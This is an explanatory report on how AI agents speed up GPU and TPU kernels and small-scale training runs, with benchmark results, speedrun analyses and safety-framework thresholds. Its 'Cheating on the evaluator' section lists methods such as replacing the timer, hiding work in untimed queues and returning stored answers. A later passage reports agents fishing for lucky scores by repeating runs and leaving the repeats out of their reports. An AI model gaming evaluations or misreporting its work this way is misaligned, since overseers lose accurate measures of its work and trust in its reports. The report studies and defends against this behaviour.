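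Many kernels are difficult to time because they finish in under a millisecond. In *JAXBench*, a benchmark for Google's TPUs, Tschand, Hong and colleagues (2026) warn that when the main processor times such short kernels, 10% to 20% of the measured time can be overhead. They instead read the time from the TPU's own records and take the median of 50 runs after five warm-up runs. Nvidia's benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, also fixes the chip's clock speed and clears its cache before each run, since leftover data would make the next run faster.

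Benchmarks usually summarise speedups with a geometric mean, which gives every kernel equal weight. If one kernel becomes four times as fast and another stays the same, the geometric mean is 2. But if the improved kernel takes 1% of a training run and the other takes 50%, the run becomes only 0.75% shorter. Doubling the speed of both kernels would give the same geometric mean but make the run 25.5% shorter.

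### Gains over PyTorch and compilers

In February 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measured an average speedup of about 1.8 times on KernelBench after removing tasks that made cheating easy. But KernelBench's usual baseline, eager PyTorch, is weak. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes a tool for estimating how fast an operation could run on a given chip, found that eager PyTorch takes on average 4.3 times the theoretical minimum time on KernelBench's single operations and 54.6 times on its complete models. A kernel could run ten times as fast as PyTorch on one of those models and still take more than five times the minimum.

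JAXBench has a stronger baseline, Google's XLA compiler, which already combines operations. For 33 of the 50 tasks, Tschand and colleagues also chose matrix sizes at which XLA's version reaches at least 60% of the TPU's peak. They tested Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, with TPU documentation and feedback on each attempt. Its best kernels were on average 1.28 times as fast as XLA's. A more structured search called Autocomp reached 1.36 times. Because little TPU kernel code is public, the documentation was important, raising the share of correct attempts from 5.8% to 37.3%.

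None of the methods sped up plain matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. XLA ran a multiplication from Llama 3.1 70B at about 79% of the chip's peak, which left room for a speedup of at most 1.27 times. The best AI-written version was 3% slower than XLA's.

Amazon's gains are much larger. In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran over a thousand agents at once on SOL-ExecBench, whose 235 problems come from 124 AI models. All the agents used Claude Opus 5.5. For each problem, a controlling agent picked an earlier kernel from an archive and gave another agent one change to try. By 11 November 2026, the kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as the baseline on 209 problems, with a median of 3.78. Two were slower than the baseline. In April, the software company Cursor and Nvidia reported a 38% speedup on the same benchmark, but Nvidia can replace the baseline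 when better versions appear, so the two results may not be comparable.

SOL-ExecBench's baseline is faster than its reference programs because Nvidia had AI agents optimise each one, using only PyTorch and standard Python packages, and kept the fastest valid version. The baseline is therefore faster than typical PyTorch code, but probably slower than a good kernel written by hand for the same chip.

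The same kernels look much better against a weaker baseline. They were 4.47 times as fast as Nvidia's baseline under the benchmark's conditions, but 11.2 times as fast as PyTorch's compiled version on Amazon's own machines. Qu and colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.19 of the difference to the higher clock speed of Amazon's machines and about 2.11 to the weaker baseline. Similarly, Hong (2026) reports that Autocomp sped up ordinary TPU code by up to 4.37 times, but production kernels, including FlashAttention, by at most 1.41 times.

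### Gains over expert kernels

For frontier developers, expert-written code is the most relevant baseline. Eight of JAXBench's tasks come with hand-written kernels, which Tschand and colleagues tuned by trying 203 combinations of settings. The tuned kernels were on average 2.08 times as fast as XLA's. Kernels from Autocomp with Gemini 3 Flash were 1.60 times as fast as XLA's, or 77% as fast as the tuned expert kernels.

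Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MaxKernel*, report that a newer system from Google produced faster kernels than the experts on the same eight tasks. Using the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reached 2.32 times XLA's speed, compared with 2.02 times for the human-written kernels, so its kernels were about 1.15 times as fast as the experts'. The paper's results for individual kernels give averages of 2.69 and 2.43, which would make the ratio 1.11. Much of the improvement over Autocomp's earlier result may come from the language model. When Tschand and colleagues switched Autocomp from Flash to Pro on five tasks, its average speedup rose from 2.35 to 3.79 times.

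MaxKernel's results varied widely. Its kernel for paged attention, a form of attention used in inference, was 2.8 times as fast as the experts', but its kernel for a version that handles texts of different lengths ran at less than a third of the experts' speed. MaxKernel's kernel was 41% faster than the experts' on a multiplication used in mixture-of-experts models, and 4% slower on ordinary FlashAttention. On plain matrix multiplication, MaxKernel's kernel and the experts' were both only 3% faster than XLA.

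The baseline can also change between tests of the same operation. In JAXBench, the experts' FlashAttention kernel took 6.45 milliseconds and was 3.91 times as fast as XLA's. In the MaxKernel tests, it took about 6.2 milliseconds but was only 2.47 times as fast, because XLA's time had fallen from 25.2 to 15.4 milliseconds. A newer version of XLA is one possible reason.

| Test | Baseline | Average speedup factor |
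|---|---|---|
| METR on KernelBench, 2025 | PyTorch | About 1.8 |
| *CompoundingKernel* | Compiled PyTorch | 11.2, partly from higher clock speed |
| *JAXBench* | XLA compiler | 1.28–1.36 |
| *CompoundingKernel* | Nvidia's optimised PyTorch | 4.40 |
| *JAXBench*, eight tasks | Expert kernels | 0.77 |
| *MaxKernel*, the same eight tasks | Expert kernels | 1.11–1.15 |

The speedups do not fall steadily as the baselines get stronger, because the tasks, chips and language models differ. Still, the only average gain reported over expert kernels is 11% to 15%, close to the 7% to 26% that Amazon's other system achieved on most of Nvidia's well-tuned training recipes.

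Suppose a kernel takes 5.3% of a training run, as Gemini's probably did. If the developor had been using XLA's version, making the kernel 2.32 times as fast would shorten the run by 0.053 × (1 − 1/2.32), or 3.0%. A developer already using an expert kernel would get only a 1.15× speedup, shortening the run by 0.7%. With algorithmic efficiency growing 3× a year, these savings equal about ten days and two days of progress, respectively.

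AlphaEvolve's 23% gain on the Gemini kernel is larger than any gain these TPU tests found for plain matrix multiplication. One likely reason is that AlphaEvolve improved a general rule that had to cover many matrix shapes. The benchmarks use one large, convenient shape, on which the compiler already does well.

### Distance from the hardware limit

A speedup factor does not show how much faster a kernel could still become. SOL-ExecBench therefore compares each kernel with the "speed of light", an estimate of the shortest time the chip would need. A kernel has to perform its arithmetic and move its data, and a chip can do both at once, so the limit is the longer of two times:

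- the number of operations divided by the chip's peak speed
- the number of bytes moved divided by the memory's peak speed

If the candidate takes time *T*, the baseline *B* and the limit is *L*, then

score = (*B* − *L*) / ((*T* − *L*) + (*B* − *L*))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Suppose two kernels each take 100 microseconds and their baselines take 300, so both have a speedup factor of 3. A kernel with a limit of 90 microseconds would score 0.95 and have almost no room to improve, while one with a limit of 10 microseconds would score 0.76 and could in theory become ten times as fast.

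This is common. Lin and colleagues compared their agents' kernels with the PyTorch references and found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup and its distance from the limit. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times the minimum time.

A weak baseline can still raise the score, though. Amazon's kernels scored 0.82 on single operations, 0.82 on combined operations and 0.91 on low-precision ones. According to Qu and colleagues, perfect kernels would be about 10, 10 and 38 times as fast as the baseline, respectively. Dividing those figures by the actual speedups shows that Amazon's kernels still take roughly 2.5, 2.8 and 4.1 times the minimum possible time. The low-precision kernels score highest although they are furthest from the limit, because their baseline is so slow that even a partial improvement closes most of the gap between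 the baseline and the limit.

Some of the remaining gap also cannot be closed, because the estimate assumes that the chip can sustain its peak speed, which power limits often prevent. For a training run, the most useful measure is still the time saved compared with the kernel the developer already uses. The hardware limit helps engineers decide which kernels are worth more work.

### Cheating on the evaluator

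A search can raise its score by exploiting the evaluator instead of writing a faster kernel. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels for Nvidia chips. The same month, a user on X traced a 100-fold speedup to a flaw in the evaluation script. The kernel had reused memory that contained the reference program's results, according to Qu and colleagues.

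Lin and colleagues rejected 589 of their own agents' submissions, or 14.5%, for cheating. The table shows the most common methods.

| Method | Submissions | How it works | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | Calculates with shorter numbers than the task requires, then converts the result back | Stricter limits on errors |
| Changing the timer | 134 | Replaces the function that reports the running time | Checking that the timing functions are unchanged |
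| Hiding work | 100 | Sends work to a queue that the timer does not measure | Banning extra queues |
| Storing answers | 67 | Returns a result saved from an earlier run | New inputs and memory addresses |

Some of these faults are hard to spot. In one case, software recorded a kernel's commands so that the chip could replay them later. The kernel did the calculation during the recording, which put the right answer in memory, but the recording was empty, so the timed replays did nothing and finished almost instantly.

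Nvidia's evaluator also uses a language model to inspect each submission's code, and people review any kernel that might become a new baseline. One drawback of these defences is that the ban on extra queues rules out some legitimate ways of running work in parallel. The AI company Recursive, which also attempted all 235 problems, repeatedly revised its own cheating detector and had people and AI models review the results.

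Stricter checks can turn an apparent speedup into a slowdown. Qu and colleagues cite *KernelBench-Verified*, a 2026 re-evaluation in which the average speed of the best model's kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times that of the baseline code they replaced.

A kernel can also pass every official test and still be wrong on other inputs. One of Amazon's kernels, for the backward pass of an attention block, ran 5.73 times as fast as the baseline because it rounded numbers more coarsely. It failed when Qu and colleagues tried matrix shapes outside the benchmark, and fixing it reduced the speedup to 4.17 times. Later versions built on the corrected kernel reached a speedup of 15.2 times. The group's final kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines. The agents write them faster than people can check them, and no available tool could prove them correct.

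MaxKernel's correctness check allowed a small fixed error plus a relative error of 1% on most tasks and 10% on a few, including a mixture-of-experts layer. A kernel that passes such a check might still make a model train worse, and a developer would have to train a model with the kernel to find out.

### Noise and the best of many runs

Running times vary slightly even when the program stays the same, so a search that keeps the fastest candidate tends to favor kernels whose timing errors made them look fast. Suppose 1,000 kernels are equally fast and each timing has a random error of 3%. The kernel with the shortest measured time will typically appear about 10% faster than average. The search may then base new candidates on that kernel, even though it is no faster than the others.

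Du, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Smith*, reduced the variation in timings to within 1% by warming up the chip, repeating each measurement and discarding outliers. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) found that timings in long agent runs sometimes varied by more than the 3% that KernelBench's method relies on, and switched from the mean to the median. Timing the winning kernel again, separately from the search, removes most of the remaining bias. Amazon's reported speedup of 4.40 times is more reliable because it comes from timings on Nvidia's machines, while the agents used only timings from Amazon's.

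An agent's results vary much more between runs than the timing measurements do. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) tested one model 20 times on the same text-search task, and its programs ran at anywhere from about half to 100 times the baseline's speed. The paper estimates that a test with one run on each of 40 kernels can reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.3 to 2 times. The gap between 1.28 and 1.36 on JAXBench could therefore easily be due to chance.

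Choosing the best of several runs therefore raises the result considerably. Across all 50 JAXBench tasks, five separate MaxKernel runs had average speedups between 1.19 and 1.42 times, with a median of 1.39. Taking the fastest kernel for each task across the five runs gave an average of 1.62 times. A developer can benefit from this gain by using the best kernel and discarding the others, but it takes five times as much computing as a single run.

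The gains from searching soon shrink. In Amazon's search, the first 2% of candidates delivered 81% of the improvement in score. Qu and colleagues also found that adding agents did not help while agents were waiting for chips to time their kernels. Changes to the testing software, including compiling kernels before reserving a chip, allowed 3.6 times as many candidates to be tested per hour.

Google's DuoDiscover addresses the same bottleneck by using fast, approximate tests to filter out weak ideas. *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (2026) adapts it to the design of prefetchers, the parts of a processor that fetch data before a program needs it. Its quick tests take between a second and 34 minutes, the next stage takes two to four hours, and a full evaluation takes over a day. There is a similar bottleneck in testing whole training runs.

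Amazon has not yet reported how its kernels affect a complete model. Qu and colleagues plan to test them in software that serves models to users, and expect a smaller gain there because such software already uses well-tuned kernels.

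## Tests on whole training runs at small scale

Timing single kernels cannot show how much sooner a whole model finishes training. Repeating a frontier run for every candidate change would cost far too much, so researchers time complete training runs of very small models. A faster kernel, a better model design and a shorter training schedule all reduce the time, so these tests cover algorithmic efficiency as well as utilisation. In 2026, AI systems' speedups on such runs ranged from 1% to more than 50-fold. The range is wide mainly because the starting code differed, and in some tests people had already been tuning it for two years.

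### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, begun in May 2024, to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. It started from the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The clock stops when the model's validation loss, which measures how badly it predicts text held back from training, reaches 3.28. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a geometric-average probability of about 1 in 27. Contestants must use the same text and chips, but they can change the model's design, its kernels and almost everything else. The code behind each record is public, and the next contestant builds on it.

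In April 2026 METR examined the first 77 records. Over 22 months, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Most of this came from applying research that was already published. Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work multiplied the speed by a further 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest multiplied it by another 1.6. One contributor gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released attention library.

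Progress slowed once the contest had caught up. According to a later METR analysis, training time fell by 57% between January 2025 and April 2026. This is a speedup of about 2× a year, including gains from better kernels.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI system together with a person. Hiverge's system improved how the chips share the work, Intology's Locus merged several steps of the loss calculation into one kernel, and Aster Lab's system improved a kernel's use of memory. Station, from Dualverse AI, changed the training schedule. It also found that the compiled code had silently ignored one setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

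METR rated how hard each idea was to find, and classed none of these four as deep. But most recent human records were no deeper, so four cases are too few to show that AI systems have shallower ideas than people do. METR also could not tell how many attempts failed, how much compute the systems used or how closely people directed them.

### METR's test of six agents

Agents were weak at this kind of work until recently. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) found that the best agents of the time struggled to reproduce known speedrun records, even with detailed hints about what to change.

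In July 2026 METR tested whether six agents, each using a different language model, could find new improvements on their own, and counted what they spent. The agents started from the 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds, and had continuous access to 32 H100 chips. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on chips and language-model use. After agents tried to cheat in early versions of the test, METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files the agents could not edit.

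Noise in the timings made the agents' progress look larger in their own logs than it was, so METR re-timed each claimed improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had gained nothing. GPT-5.5 had gained about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds.

METR then asked the person who maintains the speedrun which changes deserved a place in the official code. The table shows the largest ones.

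| Change | Agent | Estimated gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend a larger share of the training steps on long texts | Opus 4.8 | 0.6–0.8% | Accept |
| Shorten the reach of attention late in training | Opus 4.8 | about 0.6% | Accept, but less general |
| Keep training until the loss touches the target, then stop | Opus 4.8 | 0.55% | Reject |
| Average recent versions of the model's output layer | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Accept |
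| Stop updating part of the model when the loss is almost at the target | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Reject |
| Rewrite the code that feeds text to the chips | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Accept |

The maintainer would accept about 70% of the ideas, but those ideas provide only about 60% of the speedup for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5, leaving gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%. The rejected changes fit this contest's target too closely to be useful elsewhere. The maintainer's favourite was the new code for feeding text to the chips, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring where each training step spent its time. Most of the agents' work was less inventive. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly combinations of the same few settings.

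At the contest's recent pace of 2× a year, gains of 1% and 1.5% equal about five and eight days of progress. The agents took five days, so over that period each roughly matched or exceeded the pace of the whole community. However, an agent would have to spend ever more to sustain that pace. The newer models' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of their spending, which means each doubling of the budget added a similar amount.

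The result may also understate what agents can do. The 78th record already included some improvements by AI systems, which had probably used up some of the easier gains. METR tested agents working alone, and people working with them might achieve more. METR also tried starting from a much older record, which would have left more to find, but the models had later records in their training data. Claude Opus 4.7 referred to "known speedrun improvements" and began to apply them, so METR discarded those runs.

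### The expenditure horizon

METR summarises each agent's performance as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and human labour would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on budgets below the horizon but less on budgets above it, because agents run out of improvements sooner. If agents ever stop falling behind at large budgets, the horizon will no longer exist, and METR notes that AI research would then be automated by many definitions.

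To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six records. They had spent about 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates were too low for the six records from the interviews, so METR multiplied every estimate by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

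On this basis, Opus 4.8 has a horizon of $3,300 and GPT-5.5 has one of $2,300. METR repeated the calculation for a lower and a higher human cost. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost of a 1% gain gives the percentage gain the agent had achieved by that point.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Its gain at that point | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Its gain at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
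| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

If people can find a 1% gain for $1,000, both agents fall behind almost at once. If a 1% gain costs people $10,000, the horizons are several times as long as in METR's main estimate, mostly because the same gain is worth more, since the agents' gains are hardly any larger. The size of the gain is therefore better evidence about AI training than the horizon, which depends on an uncertain estimate of human effort.

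That estimate is probably too low. One contributor reported about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion over a year, which METR did not count. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, those hours would add about 28 to each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported spending directly. The cost of the agents could also fall, since chips made up 70% to 90% of most agents' spending and METR considers its own set-up wasteful. But METR expects cheaper experiments would hardly change the agents' largest speedup.

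The horizon also doesn't measure how much an agent saves, because at the horizon the agent has cost as much as people would have. Suppose that people need $2,500 for each 1%, and an agent finds 1% with its first $1,000 and another 0.3% with its next $2,250. It reaches its horizon at $3,250. A developer would save $1,500 by stopping the agent after $1,000 and then hiring people, but would save nothing by letting the agent run to its horizon.

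METR estimates the total human labour on the speedrun at about 1,650 hours, or $250,000. The agents' horizons are small by comparison, and METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on the speedrun so far.

### Results from newer systems

The AI company Recursive, which also attempted SOL-ExecBench, reported a larger gain in June 2026. Its system cut NanoGPT training time by 2.8%, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. METR estimates that the same reduction would take about $7,000 of human labour. Recursive's system also made training 1.3 times as fast on NanoChat, an open project for training a GPT-2-level model cheaply. NanoChat has probably been tuned less than the NanoGPT speedrun, where Recursive's system started from code that was already more than 30 times as fast as the original.

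Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) covers more models, reporting 153 trials with 18 models on a variant called the optimizer speedrun. An optimizer is the rule that turns the results of the backward pass into changes to the parameters. Contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings, and the winner is whoever reaches the target loss in the fewest training steps. Elie Bakouch explains in *the era of (auto) research* (2026) that the aim is to find the best method regardless of how long the computation takes.

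Each agent had eight H200 chips and no internet access. The agents started from a tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. An improvement counted only if the agent trained the model eight times, with random starting values it could not choose, and the average loss was low enough.

| Model | Fewest steps | Reduction | Share of the gap to the human entry | Time spent |
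|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 17% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 11% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 11% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 8% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 8% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 2% | 8% | 1.1 days |

These are each model's best results. Prime Intellect usually started at least three trials with a model and continued only the most promising one after about a day. Two trials with the same model were typically 54 steps apart at that stage, so the small gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is not evidence that either is better. Fable 5's lead is too large to dismiss as variation between trials. After 24 hours it had saved 280 steps, compared with 110 for Opus 4.8, and it saved another 284 over the following week. METR's best result came from Opus 4.8, so repeating its test with newer models would probably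 produce larger gains.

Nearly all the models found similar ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or treated a crash caused by their own mistake as evidence against it. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments, removed changes that had stopped helping, and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the method had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. None of the 153 trials produced a fundamentally new method.

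Speedups are far larger in a test that Anthropic runs each time it releases a model. Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*, which summarises Anthropic's published test results, gives 69.61× for the later Claude Mythos 5.

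### Why the gains range from 1% to 52×

| Test | Starting code | What the score measures | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 78th speedrun record | Training time | 1.01–1.015 |
| Recursive on NanoGPT | A later speedrun version | Training time | 1.03 |
| Prime Intellect, Fable 5 | Tuned baseline, well short of the best human entry | Training steps | 1.21 |
| Recursive on NanoChat | Open project | Training time | 1.3 |
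| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Code with much room for improvement | Running time | 52 |

The speedup an agent reports depends heavily on its starting code. An agent that began with the speedrun's original 45-minute program and only copied the published improvements would report a speedup of 31×. Early improvements were also cheaper to find. METR estimates that each 1% cost about $200 of labour until early 2025, less than a tenth of the later figure, partly because other researchers had already done the hard work.

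Anthropic's starting code must have been very slow, because if the amount of arithmetic and the number format stayed the same, a 52-fold speedup is possible only if the original program used less than 2% of the processor's peak speed. The runs in the earlier comparison of utilisation used 18% or more. Prime Intellect also notes that Anthropic's test runs on ordinary processors, not AI chips. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speedup and considers the comparison between models more informative. Within a year, its models went from slightly below the 4× speedup a skilled researcher achieves to far above it. The test is good evidence that models can now remove waste from slow code very quickly, but frontier developers have already removed most of the obvious waste from their own code.

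Two models took both METR's test and Prime Intellect's, so their results can be compared directly. Opus 4.8 cut training time by 1.5% from a speedrun record in METR's test, and cut training steps by 8% in Prime Intellect's, from a baseline that people had already beaten by 21%. GPT-5.5's reductions were 1% and 2%. Prime Intellect's test had an easier starting point, and its score doesn't include the time each step takes. If Fable 5's method made each step 10% slower, its 17% reduction in steps would cut training time by only 9%.

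A frontier laboratory's code is probably closer to the speedrun record than to Anthropic's starting program in how optimized it already is. It may still have more room for improvement than the record, because a laboratory often changes its models and chips, while the speedrun's contributors have spent two years on one small task. Amazon's gains of 7% to 26% on most of Nvidia's training recipes fall between the gains on the speedrun record and those on Anthropic's program.

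### Inventing a new training method

All these tests give agents quick experiments and a clear score to improve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, in which agents had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with those of SDPO, a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments.

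By a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. But Sol's method slowed training considerably, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. These percentages are shares of a gain in test scores, so they cannot be converted into a reduction in training time. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

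When both agents stopped making progress, they made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described this in its notes as fishing for better results but mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its report. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a test on training a small image classifier quickly, refers in its title to both Fable 5's leading speed and its exploitation of the rules. Prime Intellect, by contrast, found no cheating in hundreds of automated checks, probably in part because its rules fixed the number of runs and their random starting values.

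Newer models did better on Epoch AI's test, but they had an advantage. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly implementing SDPO, which it evidently recalled from its training data. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's results, and nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble implementing even a known idea well. However, the test covers only one human invention, and another might have been easier to find or copy.

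Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human entry on the optimizer speedrun but did not improve on the existing method here. Careful testing of ideas similar to published ones works well on the optimizer task, and each run is short. Post-training experiments usually take longer, so the same compute budget allows fewer of them. If each took 100 GPU-hours, for example, 3,000 GPU-hours would allow only 30.

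### Research agents and algorithm search

METR, Prime Intellect and Epoch AI tested general research agents. Each agent gets a goal, chips and a program to improve, and it decides which experiments to run, how often to repeat them, when to stop and what to report. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, can edit only the code that a person has marked, and fixed software runs the search.

This freedom lets an agent find problems that nobody thought to include in a search. GPT-5.5 found slow code for feeding text to the chips, and Kimi K3 built its own tools for simulating optimizers before starting training runs. But a research agent can stop too early or report a lucky result as a discovery. METR's software had to keep prompting agents to continue, because they often declared the work finished without trying very hard. AlphaEvolve's search continues for as long as its user wants, and its evaluator records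 every score, although noise can still make a score misleading.

Fable 5's failure to invent a post-training method is therefore weak evidence about whether a restricted search can find a better kernel. In a restricted search, people choose the problem, and a small training run can evaluate each candidate. One NanoGPT run uses eight chips for about 86 seconds, or 0.19 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, running 5,000 candidates once each would cost about $1,900, not counting the time to start each program. A similar search on frontier training runs would be impossible, so developers have to search at small scale and hope the improvements carry over.

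### Muon and the transfer to large runs

The best example of an improvement that did carry over to large models is Muon, an optimizer introduced in the third speedrun record. Chinese developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

For each matrix of parameters, the backward pass produces a matrix *G* of suggested changes. A matrix can be broken down as

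*G* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

where *U* and *V* contain directions and Σ contains the size of the change in each direction. A few directions usually dominate. Muon keeps the directions but makes the sizes roughly equal, so that the model also learns from the weaker ones. Calculating the breakdown exactly at every step would be slow. Muon instead scales *G* down until every size is at most 1, then repeatedly applies a formula that needs only matrix multiplications and changes each size *x* to

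3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵

A size of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. Further rounds keep it roughly between 0.7 and 1.2.

Making the sizes more equal does not necessarily improve training. In one of Prime Intellect's trials, Kimi K3 looked for better coefficients and found a set that brought the sizes to within 0.1% of 1 in precise arithmetic. The model trained with them reached a loss of 3.2890, slightly worse than 3.2868 with the standard coefficients. The improvement measured on the formula alone did not carry over to a small training run, and results from small runs can also fail to hold in large ones.

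Some speedrun improvements help only in short runs. GPT-5.5 gained 0.1% to 0.2% by no longer updating some small groups of parameters during the last 40 or so steps. The same change would save almost nothing in a frontier run, which takes far more steps than the speedrun's 1,500 or so. The maintainer judged that many of the agents' adjustments would be less useful for other models. Muon changes every step of training, and METR suggests that its benefit may grow with scale. But people invented Muon, and METR gives no example of a record-setting change credited to AI that has been used in a frontier model.

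AI agents have also developed a method that did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Anthropic had a group of agents work on how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

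How much of a small gain carries over to a larger run therefore has to be tested. If half of the speedup that the maintainer accepted from Opus 4.8 carried over to a frontier run, that run would be about 0.45% shorter, which equals a day and a half of algorithmic progress at 3× a year. An idea as widely useful as Muon could save much more, but even people have rarely found such ideas.

Tests closer to real training are much more expensive. OpenRSI, a research collaboration that includes several American universities, plans a pretraining task with a series of models from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Each run of the task would take 18,432 H100-hours, as much chip time as 97,000 NanoGPT runs, and would cost about $37,000 at $2 an hour. Even the largest model would have less than 1% of DeepSeek-V3's parameters.

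## Whether the speedups change the pace of AI research

A developer that cuts its training time by 1% gets a few days ahead of where it would otherwise be. The gain matters much more if it also speeds up the research behind later gains, because a faster pace adds to the lead every month. Discovery systems could plausibly do this, but in 2026 the strongest evidence of faster research came from general agents, which write code, run experiments and monitor training runs for researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

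### Three tests of strategic significance

A gain can be "strategically significant" by any of three tests. It passes the rate test if it speeds up progress from then on, rather than bringing it forward once. It passes the lead test if it puts its owner months ahead of competitors. It passes the threshold test if it brings AI-driven research to a level at which a leading developer's own safety framework requires stronger safeguards.

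The 1% cut in Gemini's training time fails the lead test, since it equals only 3.3 days of progress if algorithms improve 3× a year. At that rate, a three-month lead would require speeding up the whole run by a factor of 1.32, or 1.78 if algorithms improve 10× a year. Better kernels could in theory deliver that much, but competitors can use the same methods. Google sells AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers, and Amazon has released its agent for tuning training runs.

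According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 defines the company's threshold by the pace of progress. The threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects a rate of improvement in capabilities twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from faster growth in computing or other inputs.

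Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much, compared with 2024, as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months running, a generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets one level at progress substantially faster than the historical rate, without giving a number, and another at a system that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

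Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, is the easiest to compare with a kernel speedup. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the pace requires effective compute to grow 15 × 15, or 225×, in a year. Discovery systems would have to supply the extra factor of 15, which takes about 270 successive 1% cuts in training time, or more than five a week. Better kernels alone cannot supply that factor. If a developer raised utilisation from 40% to 100% in one year, its effective compute would grow 37.5×. Its pace would be only 34% above normal that year and would return to normal the next.

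### How research effort feeds back

Economic models of AI research describe the feedback with a number *r*, the returns to research effort. In these models, doubling cumulative research effort multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^*r*, so efficiency doubles if *r* = 1 and quadruples if *r* = 2.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the amount they do is proportional to algorithmic efficiency, because better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before. But the researchers have meanwhile become 2^*r* times as productive, so the new doubling takes

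2 / 2^*r* = 2^(1 − *r*)

times as long as the last one.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | It slows down |
| 1 | 1 | It continues at a steady pace |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | It accelerates by itself |

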